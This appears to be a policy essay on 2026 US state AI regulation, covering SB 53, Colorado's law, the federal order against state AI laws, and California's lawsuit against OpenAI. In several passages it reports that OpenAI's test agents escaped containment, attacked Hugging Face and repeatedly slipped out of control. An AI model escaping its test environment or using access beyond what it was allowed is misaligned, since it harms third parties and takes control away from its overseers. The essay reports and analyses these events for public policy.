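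In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that California's SB 53 requires, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI did publish tests under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

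The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. If a court found three, the penalty could not exceed $3 million, which OpenAI would barely notice. The harm to its reputation from being found to have broken a safety law might be greater. The case also suggests that companies have a perverse incentive to promise very little in their frameworks, since they will then rarely break a promise.

Employees could tell the state about violations that outsiders can't see, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's own protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on older, more general laws.

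The largest gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. The law defines most reportable incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and this attack injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal was fairly narrow, covering conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

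In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations his administration published two months later. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing while a company trains, develops and deploys a model. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement.

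These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But he has signed two laws that would help carry them out. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado passed a law covering "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something similarly important. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

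The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The new act drops the general duty of care and concentrates on disclosure. From January 2027, businesses have to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in such a decision. A person who gets an unfavorable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review. The attorney general enforces the act.

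The Justice Department may have hastened this retreat by joining xAI's lawsuit against the old law in April. But Colorado might well have weakened the law without any federal pressure. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it, businesses complained about it for two years, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, before President Trump's order against state AI laws.

### The order against state AI laws

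President Trump signed that order on December 11, 2025, after Congress declined to block the state laws. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered too onerous.

States with such laws could lose what remained of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband program after they had paid for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

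#### The argument about conflicting rules

The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for startups that can't afford many lawyers. It also objects that one state can regulate the whole country. This second point is largely right, because developers don't build a separate model for each state. A safety framework written for California affects how a model behaves in Texas, whose residents don't elect California's legislators.

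The administration's argument that state laws conflict is weaker for frontier models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A company can meet both incident deadlines in the table by using the shorter one each time, and the revenue threshold exempts startups from the main duties. The administration has a better case against laws on the uses of AI, which differ more and affect many small businesses. For example, a company selling hiring software in 20 states may have to interpret 20 definitions of an automated decision.

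The order also said that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers to avoid producing different results for different groups. This is possible if a law penalizes unequal results regardless of cause. But a business can also reduce discrimination by correcting bad data or dropping an irrelevant question, neither of which makes an answer less true.

#### Its legal force

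An executive order cannot override a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

Opponents of state AI laws can argue that the laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information, but a description of safety tests is closer to an ordinary product disclosure than a report on content moderation is.

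The funding conditions also have a legal weakness, because Congress must state the conditions of a grant clearly and it didn't mention AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021. Poor rural states have much more reason to worry about the threat than rich ones, although only the leftover money is at risk. West Virginia's entire allocation was about $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its yearly general budget, while California's was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of what the state spends in a year.

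#### What the administration has done since

The Justice Department has taken xAI's side in two lawsuits that the company had already filed. It became a party to the case against Colorado. In August 2026 it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party.

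In July the administration published a proposal against state laws that it considers ideological. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and to work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

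The order has not stopped the largest states from acting. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump signed the order, and California has since passed several more AI laws. The order's effect on smaller states is harder to see, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill for fear of losing a federal grant leaves no record of the reason.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

States can also use laws that were not written for AI. On June 1, 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general announced what he called the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2026). Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On October 14, eight more states filed coordinated suits in their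 own courts. They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

California's suit, filed on November 16, is the most relevant to frontier models because it concerns how OpenAI develops them. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

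In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, which is common, but according to the complaint it then missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was therefore foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

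Bonta sued under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, perhaps because the attack fell outside SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and its usual penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. The state could ask for much more by counting one violation for every customer OpenAI misled, and courts have accepted similar methods in other cases. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

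Public nuisance law lets a state act against conduct that harms a whole community. Local governments in California used it to sue lead paint manufacturers in 2000, won, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Frontier models change every few months, so even a four-year case would end with an order about obsolete systems, unless the judge imposed temporary limits first.

Charles (2026) reported in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* that Blanche, the US attorney general, says the country doesn't need new AI laws because existing ones are enough. The lawsuit gives his view some support, since a state needed no AI statute to take the country's best-known AI company to court within four months of the attack. But other developers can't learn from an undecided lawsuit how securely they must isolate a model, and a rule could have set that standard before the attack.

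Bonta also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to produce more and punish it if it refuses.

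### How much expertise the states have

Like federal officials, state officials have difficulty finding people who understand frontier models, and most have less money to hire them. When Migineishvili and colleagues did their study, 31 states had set up committees on AI, partly because legislators lacked technical knowledge and resources. The researchers analyzed the 18 state reports then available. The committees emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, and their discussion of the risks tended to be so brief and vague that a legislator could hardly use it to write a testing requirement.

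*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five interviewed before it released an AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. The paper also analyzes 49 policy documents from 19 states. An AI model helped classify the text, and people reviewed its work.

Limited capacity became part of the study because the first five members raised it. They described making decisions with whatever knowledge, capacity and time they had. Authority was also divided, as the governor's office, the legislature, the courts and individual agencies each controlled part of AI policy. Gaikwad and colleagues think both problems help explain why the state has rules for tracking its own AI systems but few for the people those systems affect. For example, agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but a person who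 gets no notice has no right to enforce this requirement. The roadmap gives named officials dates in 2026 and 2027 for filling such gaps.

Nine people on one council can't represent 50 states, and they mainly discussed how a government uses AI, which is easier to regulate than how OpenAI trains its models. North Carolina also started early, so some other states are probably less prepared.

California is unusual because it can borrow expertise from its universities and from former federal officials. The four outside experts who advised on the November recommendations included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. So California now has access to some of the expertise that the federal government lost, at least part-time.

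States and AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Ziosi explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices partly because they hold much of the technical expertise. That makes the law cheaper to run, but the state still needs people who can judge whether a company's safety framework is adequate.

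The proposed shutdown power would demand much more, because an official in Sacramento might have only hours to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to turn off. The Commerce Department could consult a federal testing center when it faced a similar decision over Fable 5, but it still acted on evidence that Anthropic said was badly incomplete.

### What states lose when federal findings stay secret

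States have long relied on federal standards to save the work of writing their own. Colorado's 2024 law gave some legal protection to companies that followed the latest version of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and Texas has a similar provision. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards. This reliance means that the federal government can change what a state law requires in practice. The administration has told NIST to remove certain topics from its framework, which state laws refer to.

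Federal tests are harder for states to replace than federal standards. The testing center can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and it gives models from different companies the same tests, while each developer chooses its own. If the center finds a serious danger in an American model and publishes nothing, as officials reportedly instructed in June 2026, California may know only what the developer has reported, and could not tell whether that model was more dangerous than competing models.

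A state has few ways to get such a finding from a federal agency. State courts generally can't force the agency to hand over records or let its employees testify. The state could file a Freedom of Information Act request, but the agency can refuse to release classified material and trade secrets. Even a one-paragraph public summary would help, because an attorney general could use it to decide which documents to demand from the company.

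States can legally demand a good deal of information directly from companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and reports, and to send the state incident reports and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An attorney general can subpoena internal test results and question engineers under oath. OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 80 escapes in its answers to a state investigation, and the public would probably not have learned it from the federal government.

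However, a subpoena can produce only the results of tests that a company has already run. If a developer never checked whether its model helps with chemical weapons, there is no result to hand over, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test the model itself. The independent organizations created by SB 813 could eventually fill this gap, provided developers give them enough access and somebody checks the quality of their work.

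Smaller states get some benefit from California's SB 53 without passing laws of their own, because anyone can read the frameworks companies publish under it. But the law keeps incident reports out of public records, so an official in Ohio may learn of a serious incident only if California or the company chooses to share it.

Many state officials want the federal government to do more. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Because 40 attorneys general had opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws the year before, many of them probably want federal rules in addition to their own.
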